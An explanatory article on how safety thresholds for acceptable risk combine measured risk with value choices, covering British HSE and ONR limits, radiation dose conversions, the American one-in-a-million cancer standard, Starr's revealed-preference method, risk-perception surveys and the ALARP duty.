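# Acceptable risk: the value choices inside safety thresholds

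## Risk, safety and the parts of a safety threshold

Acceptable risk is the amount of risk that a person, a company or a society will live with in return for some benefit. The idea is central to safety engineering and to the regulation of dangerous industries, where it usually takes the form of a number. A nuclear regulator limits the yearly radiation dose for people who live near a power station. A chemical company calculates how often a leak might kill someone and compares the result with a fixed limit. Each of these limits combines measurements with a decision about how much danger to permit, but readers easily mistake them for measurements because they appear beside measured quantities in technical documents.

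A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine or the traffic on a busy road. Risk is the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, together with the severity of that harm. People blur probability and severity in everyday speech. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, gives the example of a spectator at a horse race who calls a high fence "risky". The spectator usually means that a fall would be nasty, and may think a fall is quite unlikely. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), anyone estimating a risk therefore has to consider an event, its probability and its severity.

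When someone crosses a road, the traffic is the hazard. In the early 1990s, by HSE's count, traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, or roughly one in 11,000 of a population of about 56 million. That figure is an estimate of risk, which is how likely and how large a harm is. It is an average, and someone who walks across a main road every day runs a different risk from someone who rarely leaves the house.

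Suppose a town council decides to build a pedestrian crossing at every junction where cars have killed more than one person in ten years. The council has set a threshold, a number at which a decision changes. Accident records supply the count for each junction, but the council chose the figure of one death in ten years, perhaps to suit its budget. A junction does not become safe when its count falls just below the threshold. In *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, similarly warns its inspectors that adjusting an estimate slightly so that it meets a target "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

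Regulators look at risk to life in two ways. Individual risk is the chance that a hazard kills one particular person, often the most exposed, in a year. Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once, whoever they are. Suppose 1,000 people live in a village beside a chlorine tank, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a leak each year. If leaks kill one person at a time, someone dies about once in a thousand years. If any leak would kill everybody, all 1,000 people die together about once in a million years. Individual risk is the same in both cases, and so is the average number of deaths per year. Many people would still think the second case worse, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

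Numbers this small are hard to picture. HSE compares a chance of one in a million to that of picking one specific grain from a pound of sugar, which contains about a million grains. It puts the yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about one in a million, and the risk of death by lightning at one in ten million. The yearly risk of dying from any cause is far larger. When HSE wrote, it was about 1 in 1,100 for a British man of 20 and 1 in 600 for a man of 40. No activity brings this risk to zero, since even staying at home has risks, so nothing would be safe if "safe" meant free of risk.

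### Tolerable and acceptable risk

British regulators deal with this by distinguishing risks that people tolerate from risks that people accept. The distinction came out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. According to HSE, people had until then tended to let experts judge the extent of industrial risks, and some of those experts believed the public only wanted to hear that there was no risk.

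HSE defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of certain benefits, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk do not regard it as negligible, so they keep it under review and reduce it further if and when they can. Accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". Lightning is close to being an accepted risk, because people take a few simple precautions and otherwise ignore it. Road traffic is a better example of a tolerated risk. People drive despite the deaths, but governments keep redesigning roads and passing laws to reduce the number killed.

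For industrial risks, HSE turns the distinction into three tests. An inspector asks whether a risk is so great that the regulator must refuse it, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. If it lies between these levels, the operator must reduce it to "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the benefits of the activity and the cost of further reduction. The scheme therefore needs an upper threshold, which separates intolerable risks from tolerable ones, and a lower threshold, below which regulators now call a risk broadly acceptable and do not normally press for further reduction.

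Both thresholds apply to people who may never have agreed to the risk. A weekend rock climber decides for himself whether the pleasure is worth the danger, but a dam endangers the people just below it while others further away share the benefit. HSE concluded that such questions need public discussion and representative institutions, and that experts alone should not make the final judgement about whether a risk is tolerable. It still left experts the large task of giving the people who bear the risk the best technical advice available.

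### Measuring risk and judging safety

A similar division of labour was already familiar in the United States. William Lowrance's *Of acceptable risk* (1976) treated measuring risk and judging safety as different activities. According to a review of the book in Physics Today, scientists and engineers cannot evaluate safety and "can only measure or estimate risk". The public or its representatives then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and calling a product safe means that they have decided it is.

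Two people can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about safety. Both may accept that a certain ladder causes one serious fall per 100,000 users a year, but one finds that risk acceptable for a cheap ladder and the other wants a wider base. More accident data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the rate of falls.

Lowrance's distinction rules out calling something "safe" on the basis of a measured risk alone, without stating how much risk is too much. Measuring risk still requires judgement, because a scientist has to choose data and a model, and where observations run out, the choice of model can matter a great deal. The distinction also leaves room for scientists in the debate about what is acceptable, and the same review called for more of them to take part in public safety issues and to explain the limits of their findings.

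### The parts of 0.02 millisieverts

ONR's radiation objective for people outside a nuclear site is an example of a threshold that combines measurement and judgment in one number. ONR's 2014 principles set the objective at a dose of no more than 0.02 millisieverts a year from radiation sources on the site. A millisievert is a thousandth of a sievert, a unit of radiation dose adjusted for how much harm different kinds of radiation do to different parts of the body. The legal limit is fifty times higher, at 1 millisievert a year. At 0.02 millisieverts, ONR's inspectors need not ask for further improvements, although the operator must still make any that are reasonably practicable.

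ONR explains the figure by converting it into a risk of death. For members of the general population it uses a coefficient of 5% per sievert: a dose of one sievert gives a person a 5% chance of dying from the effects. The conversion is a multiplication:

yearly risk of death = yearly dose × risk per sievert

0.00002 sieverts × 0.05 per sievert = 0.000001

The result is one in a million a year, the level that HSE had proposed as broadly acceptable. Someone who begins with the risk and wants the dose divides instead:

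yearly dose = chosen risk ÷ risk per sievert

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 millisieverts

The 5% input is an estimate of what radiation does to human bodies, and better evidence could show it to be wrong. Officials chose the other input, the one-in-a-million level. People can argue that this level is too strict or too lax, but no experiment on radiation could disprove it.

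Nobody has observed the 5% figure at doses anywhere near 0.02 millisieverts. Researchers can count extra cancers among people who received much larger doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, but to estimate the risk at very small doses they have to assume how risk changes with dose. They usually use the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, as AIP (the American Institute of Physics) explains, the increase in cancer risk is directly proportional to the dose and no dose is free of risk. A dose of 0.02 millisieverts, which is a fifty-thousandth of a sievert, therefore brings a fifty-thousandth of the 5% risk. ONR's use of one percentage for both the legal limit and the much lower objective depends on this proportionality.

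Researchers cannot check the model directly at this level. On HSE's figures, about 1,670 of a million men aged 40 would die within a year. If each of the million received 0.02 millisieverts, the model predicts that the dose would eventually kill one of them, and no study could distinguish that death from the rest. The coefficient is therefore extrapolated from findings at high doses, and scientists can reasonably disagree about the extrapolation. Resolving that disagreement would tell us more about what radiation does, but would not settle how much risk a neighbour of a power station should have to bear.

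If the broadly acceptable level were one in 100,000 a year and the science stayed the same, the yearly dose would rise tenfold, to 0.00001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.0002 sieverts, or 0.2 millisieverts. A change in the science alone would produce the same rise only if the coefficient fell from 5% to 0.5%. The table gives the yearly dose for two chosen risks and three coefficients. ONR uses only the 5% coefficient.

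| Chosen risk of death per year | 2.5% per sievert | 5% per sievert | 10% per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.04 mSv | 0.02 mSv | 0.01 mSv |
| One in 100,000 | 0.4 mSv | 0.2 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

Britain's Health Protection Agency (HPA) recommended a yearly limit of one in 100,000 on the risk to a representative of the more highly exposed people near a radioactive waste disposal facility, for processes and events that affect the facility. For the years in which people operate and actively supervise the site, it recommended a dose of no more than 0.15 millisieverts. At 5% per sievert, that is a risk of 7.5 in a million, so the two recommendations are close, and both are well above one in a million. However, they are upper constraints, whereas ONR's 0.02 is a point at which inspectors may stop pressing, so somebody also has to decide what a threshold is for.

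The division shows what 0.02 millisieverts amounts to, but not the full history of the figure. ONR carried it over from its 1992 principles, and also cites evidence given to the 1990 public inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C power station. That evidence suggested that new plants on undeveloped sites could reasonably achieve such a dose. For the legal limit, ONR calculates in the opposite direction, starting from the 1 millisievert fixed by regulations and arriving at a risk of 5 in 100,000 a year. HSE had proposed one in 10,000 as the highest risk that a member of the public should bear, which would convert to 2 millisieverts, but ONR kept the stricter figure of 1 millisievert.

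The wording of the objective reflects further decisions. It applies to one site, so a person who lives near two sites could receive a dose from each. It covers a calendar year rather than, for example, a lifetime. The conversion counts deaths but not illnesses that people survive. It also treats all deaths alike, although most radiation deaths come years after the exposure and shorten a life, while a road accident may kill a child on the spot. HSE acknowledged that counting deaths this way creates some bias against radiation in comparisons with other risks.

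Regulators have recently proposed changing the chosen parts but not the estimated part. In a consultation that opened in July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed raising the off-site figure from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts. It cited the doses likely around nuclear sites, how accurately instruments can measure them, and experience with existing and modern designs, but no new risk coefficient. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts corresponds to a risk of five in a million a year, yet ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps one in a million as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk. The two figures would match only if the coefficient were 1% per sievert. The draft also renames the objective a "regulatory focus level". Inspectors were not required to seek improvements below it under the 2014 edition, and the draft guidance is that they should not. ONR plans to revisit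 the framework after a government panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk, amid a dispute about whether ministers or regulators should define it.

The United States offers a parallel case. In May 2025, an executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the rule that exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable". The order described the rule as "predicated on" the model, in a passage quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The commission's July 2026 proposal would drop the rule, keep the model with a narrower application, and leave existing dose limits unchanged, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change by saying that the rule no longer works, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator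 prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026).

The proposal is internally consistent, whatever its merits. The model treats harm as proportional to dose, even at the lowest doses, so it implies that every reduction in dose prevents some harm, however little. Whether a company must pay for the next reduction depends on how much money and effort a small cut in risk is worth, which is not part of the model.

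A "safe" dose, or a safe distance from a chlorine tank, depends on both findings and decisions, although asking for one sounds like a request for information. The answer is a single number, and the person who receives it seldom sees which parts are findings and which are decisions.

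## Limits on individual risk and where the numbers come from

Most limits on individual risk are published without the reasoning behind them, but HSE explained how it reached the British ones in a few paragraphs of its 1992 tolerability document. It arrived at four figures, each a chance of death per year: 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, 1 in 100,000 for people near a new nuclear power station, and 1 in a million as the broadly acceptable level. HSE based each figure on both something it observed and something it decided.

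### The British limits

HSE started with workers, because industrial accident statistics give some idea of the risks they run. Offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers had some of the most dangerous jobs in Britain. The statistics had gaps, so HSE could not put exact figures on these jobs, but it judged that a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE concluded that it was reasonable to set the limit for workers at about 1 in 1,000 a year.

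The death rates are rough observations. To get from them to a limit, HSE had to assume that people who do a dangerous job accept its risk. It also chose to look at the riskiest large groups rather than the typical worker. HSE put the average risk in manufacturing at about 1 in 20,000, so a limit at that average would have been twenty times stricter. The limit also depends on when HSE looked, because the same reasoning would have produced a lower number if mines and oil platforms had already been safer by 1992.

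HSE used the same risk estimate as ONR, 5% per sievert, so the workers' limit corresponds to a radiation dose of 20 millisieverts a year. The legal limit for radiation workers was still 50 millisieverts a year, which carries a risk of 1 in 400. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection had revised its estimates of the risk, and this had recently led the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, to issue guidance that would in effect hold workers to 20 millisieverts.

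Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into Hinkley Point C, suggested a further limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE thought this useful as a check for managers but declined to make it a standard, because the average depends on who is counted. Suppose 100 workers each run a risk of 1 in 1,000. If the company adds 400 office staff who run almost no risk to the count, the average falls to about 1 in 5,000 without making anyone safer.

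HSE argued that if 1 in 1,000 was the most risk a worker should face, the maximum for a member of the public from any single large plant had to be at least ten times lower, so it set the public limit at 1 in 10,000. Its reasons were that workers know about the risks they run and have some choice, whereas people who live near a plant cannot choose, and some of them are especially susceptible to harm. These are good reasons for a lower limit, but they would support a factor of five or fifty as well as they support ten. HSE also remarked that 1 in 10,000 "as it happens" equals the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The comparison makes the figure easier to grasp, but HSE had already reached it by dividing the worker limit by ten.

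The figure for new nuclear stations came from Barnes, who proposed 1 in 100,000 as the limit of acceptable risk to the public. HSE took him to mean that he could accept Hinkley Point C if it put nobody at a higher risk than that. Because this was a judgement about one power station, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in every industry. It adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark only for new nuclear stations, because they could broadly achieve it. Engineers can work out what risk level a new station can achieve, but whether a regulator should demand it is a separate question.

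HSE based the lowest of the four figures on the risks that people ignore. A risk of one in a million a year is about the same as the risk of electrocution at home, which killed about 40 people a year in Britain, and about a hundred times smaller than the risk on the roads. HSE believed that a risk of this size does not worry people or change their ordinary behaviour, provided that it brings some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. It also adds very little to the other risks of life, and would raise a 40-year-old man's chance of dying within the year by less than a tenth of one per cent.

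The table separates the observations from the decisions.

| Yearly risk of death | Where it applies | What HSE observed | What HSE decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Maximum for workers | Approximate risk in the most dangerous large occupations | Doing the job counts as accepting the risk, and the riskiest large groups set the limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | Maximum for the public from one large plant | Neighbours have no choice, and some are specially susceptible | The public's limit is a tenth of the workers' limit |
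| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | New stations can broadly achieve it | New stations should do what they can achieve |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable level | Approximate risk of electrocution at home | Regulators need not press for costly improvements when people would normally ignore a risk of this size |

### One in a million in the United States

American regulators also use the figure of one in a million, but they usually mean a person's extra chance of developing cancer over a lifetime. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), where 10-6 means one in a million, the toxicology consultant Kathryn Kelly tried to find out where the figure came from. She believed that the standard had wasted billions of dollars at hazardous waste sites, so her conclusions are those of a critic. Her history of the figure is more useful because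 it rests on published rules and the recollection of a scientist who was involved.

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in American cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy any that year. The advice nearly ruined the cranberry industry. According to Kelly, the department then asked the National Cancer Institute to help determine which cancer-causing substances were safe and at what levels. Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at the institute, had to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test would need.

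The number of animals a test needs depends on what "safe" means. If 300 animals receive a substance and none develops cancer, a statistician can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million cancer-free animals. Mantel and his colleague Ray Bryan therefore needed a definition of safety before they could design a test, and in a 1961 article they assumed, for the sake of discussion, that "safe" meant a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer. Mantel was later asked how he had chosen the number and said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

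The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number to regulate diethylstilbestrol, a growth promoter given to cattle that can cause cancer. A 1958 law known as the Delaney Clause allowed no residue of such drugs in human food. But a laboratory can't detect residue below a certain amount, so the FDA had to decide how sensitive the test should be. According to Kelly, its 1973 proposal adopted Mantel and Bryan's 1 in 100 million. The final rule of 1977 used 1 in a million, a hundred times less strict, which the FDA described as the maximum lifetime risk that is "essentially zero". The FDA had asked for public comment on the threshold and received two comments on the proposed rules. It also stated that nobody should read the figure as an acceptable level of residue in meat.

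Other regulators later used one in a million for pesticides and hazardous waste clean-up. When Kelly and her colleagues telephoned the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others, no official at an agency that used the figure could explain its basis. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning. Another had assumed somebody liked the sound of the phrase, and a third said it had seemed "doable".

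Regulators can defend a number that began as a guess if they have a reason for choosing it, but a reason that works for animal drugs may not work for waste sites. The FDA used a risk of one in a million to decide when a residue was too small to consider further. At a waste site, the same figure can become a target that somebody must pay to reach. Kelly compared using the figure this way to setting a speed limit of one mile per hour on a motorway. Someone might treat that speed as standing still when they can't tell whether a car is moving, but it would be absurd as a limit.

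In its 1986 manual for hazardous waste sites, the EPA asked for clean-ups that left a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. In 1990 it changed the stricter end of the range to 1 in a million. Under the 1990 rules, that level is the "point of departure" for discussing a site, and the final level depends on local conditions. Kelly quotes a lawyer who helped draft these rules and defended the range, arguing that a single strict level would have ruled out many remedies before anyone could compare them.

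In practice, federal agencies often allowed more risk. According to Kelly, Travis and colleagues examined 132 federal regulatory decisions and concluded that the government accepted a risk of about 1 in 10,000. Kelly also reports that the target risks in EPA rules on arsenic differed by a factor of a million.

### A year or a lifetime

The British and American figures are easy to confuse because both involve one in a million, but HSE's is a risk per year and the American one is a risk per lifetime. For small, steady risks, the lifetime risk is close to the yearly risk multiplied by the length of a life, which the table assumes is 70 years.

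| Limit | Risk per year | Risk over 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's maximum for the public | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 140 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | about 1 in 14,000 |
| Less strict end of the EPA's range | about 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stricter end of the EPA's range | about 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million |

The level at which British inspectors stop pressing for improvements is therefore close to the highest risk in the EPA's usual range. The American figures are also stricter than they look, because they count everyone who develops cancer, including those who survive it, and apply to an upper-bound estimate that is probably higher than the true risk. But few people live beside the same factory for 70 years, so the lifetime figures for HSE's limits overstate the risk to most neighbours.

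Around 1990, the United States Congress considered a law that would have closed any factory causing an extra lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Ochert (2000), in *It's a question of balance*, writes that the proposal dismayed the risk analyst John Graham, who pointed out that a newborn American has four chances in a million of being killed by a falling aircraft. Graham's comparison shows how strict the law would have been, but it does not establish that a factory may impose the same risk as falling aircraft, because people have not agreed to that risk either.

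### Starr's inference from history

Graham's aircraft, HSE's miners and the 132 federal decisions all involve inferring which risks people find acceptable from the risks they already run. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), turned this reasoning into a general method. He thought society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its social costs by trial, error and later correction. If he was right, an analyst can use accident records to work out how much risk society will accept for a given benefit.

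This kind of inference is called revealed preference because it relies on what people do, not what they say. It avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire, where nobody has to live with the answers. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote Starr's two assumptions: that national accident records were good enough to reveal consistent patterns of death, and that the preferences behind those patterns lasted long enough to be useful for prediction.

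Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in money. He found that the public seemed willing to accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than the risks it would accept from involuntary ones, such as the supply of electricity. He also suggested that people use the risk of death from disease as a yardstick for other risks. His third finding was a formula:

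acceptable risk ∝ benefit³

Under this formula, people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr first found this pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that risk rises with the cube of benefit. Because most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger, they subtracted $2 an hour as pay for basic services. Risk then rose roughly in proportion to the remaining pay. Larger coal mines also paid more than smaller ones, even though the smaller mines had more accidents. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit had risk rising with benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5.

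The data on involuntary activities were even weaker. Starr had four data points, and he had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily on the graph because it had no measurable benefit. When Otway and Cohen removed it, the remaining three points showed risk rising with roughly the sixth power of benefit, so that doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary activities also crossed, which meant that the gap between them varied with the level of benefit and the figure of 1,000 had no general meaning.

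Even the position of a single point depended heavily on assumptions. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the utilities industry's output instead and got about $100. They did not claim either figure was correct. If risk rose with the cube of benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit would imply a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities.

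Starr's point about disease has a similar weakness. He noticed that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer, until nearly everyone did and the risk levelled off near that of disease. He took this to mean that society had judged the risk acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income had grown about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could afford a car.

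Otway and Cohen said that Starr had attached proper warnings to his results, but that others had treated them as laws of behaviour. They agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk affect whether people accept it. HSE relied on the same idea when it gave the public a stricter limit than workers, but neither Starr's factor of 1,000 nor HSE's factor of 10 measures how much the difference between chosen and imposed risk is worth.

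### What people say about risks they already bear

If society had already reached an acceptable balance for each technology, people should be fairly content with the risks around them. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, tested this by asking 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, skiing, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands.

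Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with almost the same instructions. Some participants considered only the benefits of each activity to society, and others considered only the risk of death. Both groups ranked the 30 activities, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity with twice the risk received 20. All participants then said whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. Those who thought it too high also said how many times safer the activity should be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where more safety would not be worth the cost of achieving it.

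The 1978 participants generally thought that current risks were too high. Their judgements of an activity's current risk also had little systematic relation to their judgements of its benefit. After the researchers adjusted each risk to the level that participants said would be acceptable, more beneficial activities had higher acceptable risks. This supports part of Starr's theory, since people do seem willing to accept more risk for more benefit, but these participants did not believe that history had produced the right balance.

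Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether it kills many people at once. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation. The first, which the researchers called "dread", covered risks that people fear instinctively and that are likely to be catastrophic or fatal. The second, "unknown" risk, covered new, delayed or poorly understood dangers and those that people do not take voluntarily. In related work by the same researchers, participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants considered them more voluntary.

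A few dozen members of a civic organisation in one state cannot represent a country, so the later study is valuable. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people from across the United States through an online labour market and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. People ranked the risks in almost the same order as they had more than three decades earlier, and the same two dimensions still explained the ranking. Dread had more influence than before, and dread now depended more on whether a risk was involuntary or uncontrollable.

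Many of the 2013 participants were also dissatisfied with existing risks. Among those who judged risk first, the average answer was that 20 of the 30 activities should be safer. On average, they wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer and nuclear power two and a half times safer, but would have accepted a slightly higher risk from commercial aviation. Some of these averages hide disagreement because they are geometric means. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept them being ten times riskier, the average suggests that handguns are acceptable as they are.

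Fox-Glassman and Weber also measured how much participants agreed with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.50 for benefits, 0.37 for risks, and 0.28 and 0.21 in the two groups that judged how much the risks should change. Participants disagreed more about what would be acceptable than about the size of the risks.

The link between risk and benefit also varies. *Characterising the Perceived Risks and Benefits of Some Health Issues* (1984) collected judgements of 15 health-related items from 159 people. For some items, people who saw more risk also saw more benefit, while for others they saw less. A single formula for trading risk against benefit, like the one Starr proposed, would not capture this variation.

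Some of the characteristics in the 1978 study, such as whether people choose a risk or can control it, are real features of the hazard. Someone who objects more to a neighbour's chemical plant than to an equally dangerous hobby may know both death rates. People do make mistakes about death rates, and a regulator should correct them, but critics of public opinion sometimes treat judgements like this one as mistakes of the same kind. Kelly, for example, complains that hazardous waste ranked near the bottom of the EPA Science Advisory Board's list of actual risks but near the top of the agency's priorities, because the public feared it.

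### Accepting an option

Fischhoff and colleagues developed a more basic objection in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk*. They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks. Each option comes with risks, costs and benefits, and whether it is acceptable depends on what else is available.

Suppose a town can disinfect its water in one of two ways. The cheaper method leaves each resident with a yearly risk of death of two in a million, and the other halves the risk but costs three times as much. The town chooses the cheaper method. A year later, a company offers a filter with the lower risk at the lower price, and the town switches. Nobody's attitude to a risk of two in a million has changed, but the town now rejects an option it accepted a year before. An analyst who looked only at the first decision might have concluded that two in a million was the town's acceptable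 risk.

The same difficulty affects the workers' limit. A miner who takes a job with a risk of 1 in 1,000 also gets a wage, perhaps a house near his family, and a way to avoid unemployment. He could consistently refuse the same risk if the benefit were cheaper electricity. HSE came close to this point when it noted that people who avoid one kind of risk are usually choosing another. It also treated Barnes's 1 in 100,000 as a condition for accepting one particular power station and refused to make it a limit for every plant in the country, which fits this argument.

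### From bearing a risk to having it imposed

Someone who bases a limit on existing risks might start from the fact that roofers run a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. They would then have to show that roofers accept this risk, that other people would accept it in their own circumstances, and that it is permissible to impose it on those people.

People can run a risk without accepting it. Some do not know how large it is, and Otway and Cohen observed that accident records cannot show what people believed at the time. Others know the risk well but have no better choice. If the only employer in a valley is a dangerous mine, the number of men who work there is much better evidence of the state of the valley's economy than of what they think of the danger.

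A level of risk that some people accept freely may not suit others. HSE estimated that five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. If acceptance by some people were enough, a chemical company could cite climbers to justify exposing its neighbours to a hundred times HSE's maximum. HSE itself rejected that kind of reasoning, noting that people demand very low levels for risks that others impose on them. Whether anyone may impose a risk without consent is a moral question that cannot be settled by facts about climbers or miners.

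Another weakness of comparing a risk with everyday dangers is that small risks add up. A risk of one in a million a year is tiny beside the other risks of life, but a hundred separate sources at that level would together give a person a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the most that HSE would tolerate from a single large plant. To judge whether a small additional risk is reasonable, a regulator needs to know how many others there are.

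Existing risks are still useful evidence. They show what engineers can achieve, give people a sense of scale, and can expose inconsistencies, as when a government spends heavily on one danger and ignores a larger one of the same kind. A regulator who proposes a limit far above the risks of comparable plants would need to explain why. But the comparison is only a reason to ask why two risks are treated differently, and the right response might be to tighten the looser standard.

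### The case for fixed limits

Even if acceptability depends on the options, the strongest reason for fixed limits is that judging each case by its total benefits can sacrifice a few people. Suppose a company can build a plant in one of two places. At the first site, ten people would each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100, so the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. At the second, a million people would each face a yearly risk of 1 in 5 million, so the expected number is 0.2. A plant at the first site would kill fewer people on average, but it would put ten people in extreme danger. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk would rule out the first site, however cheap or useful the plant might be.

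A limit on individual risk works only if the regulator applies it to the right person. HSE's nuclear inspectors therefore considered a hypothetical person in the position of greatest risk. That person's risk does not fall when the plant serves more people, and the limit entitles them to protection however much everyone else gains.

Fixed limits also make decisions more consistent. Kelly found that clean-up levels for the same contaminant varied greatly between sites, and she blamed this partly on public perception and the uneven quality of risk assessments. A common limit would leave less room for such differences, although assessors could still disagree about whether a site met it. Companies could plan for the limit before they invested, and local residents would not have to rely on their skill at negotiating. Kelly objected to inconsistent decisions, but she also preferred a flexible range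 to a single number, which gives officials more room to be inconsistent.

A limit on individual risk can leave some cases to judgment. New Jersey's guidance for waste incinerators, which Kelly quotes, treated an added cancer risk below 1 in a million as negligible and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and left anything in between to be decided case by case. This approach can protect the person at greatest risk and still let officials compare options for the cases in between. HSE's scheme is similar but adds a duty to reduce the risks in the middle.

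## As low as reasonably practicable

Between HSE's upper and lower thresholds, a British employer must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost too much for the safety it adds. Engineers call this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 says "so far as is reasonably practicable", but HSE applies the same tests to both phrases. No statute defines how much cost is too much, so judges and regulators have had to decide.

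### How an operator meets the duty

According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, the operator must first determine which of three regions a risk falls in. If the risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, the operator can usually rely on up-to-date codes and established good practice, but should still consider any obvious, cheap improvement. If it falls between these levels, the operator must make a site-specific case, which must be more thorough the closer the risk is to intolerable.

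HSE reduced that case to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first by listing possible measures, and HSE expected nearly all operators to find at least one short of shutting the plant. The operator must then adopt every measure that makes engineering sense, unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

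Most employers never need to calculate anything. The owner of a joinery workshop can fit the saw guard described in HSE's guidance, because the people who wrote it have already considered the risk, the cost and whether the guard works. HSE calls such measures "relevant good practice", and says it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what an employer does with good practice. The legal duty still applies, however, and a habit does not count as good practice merely because a whole industry shares it. New technology can also raise the standard. An old plant may lawfully run at a higher risk than a new one, because adding equipment to a finished building costs more than including it in the design.

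HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* tells inspectors to expect a formal demonstration when the work is so unusual that nobody has established good practice for it, or when there is a risk of disaster, as at a petrochemical or nuclear plant.

Relying on good practice saves effort, but an inspector can mistake one plant's solution for a general requirement. Fingleton (2025), an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, describes an example in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*. By his account, Hitachi GE submitted a boiling water reactor for British approval with its spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is normal for that type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original layout, after the argument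 had taken a lot of time and money. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR has since published a policy on good practice, emphasising that the law does not prescribe it.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

When good practice does not settle the matter, the operator has to compare cost with benefit. The legal basis for the comparison is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a measure only by showing "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant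 compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

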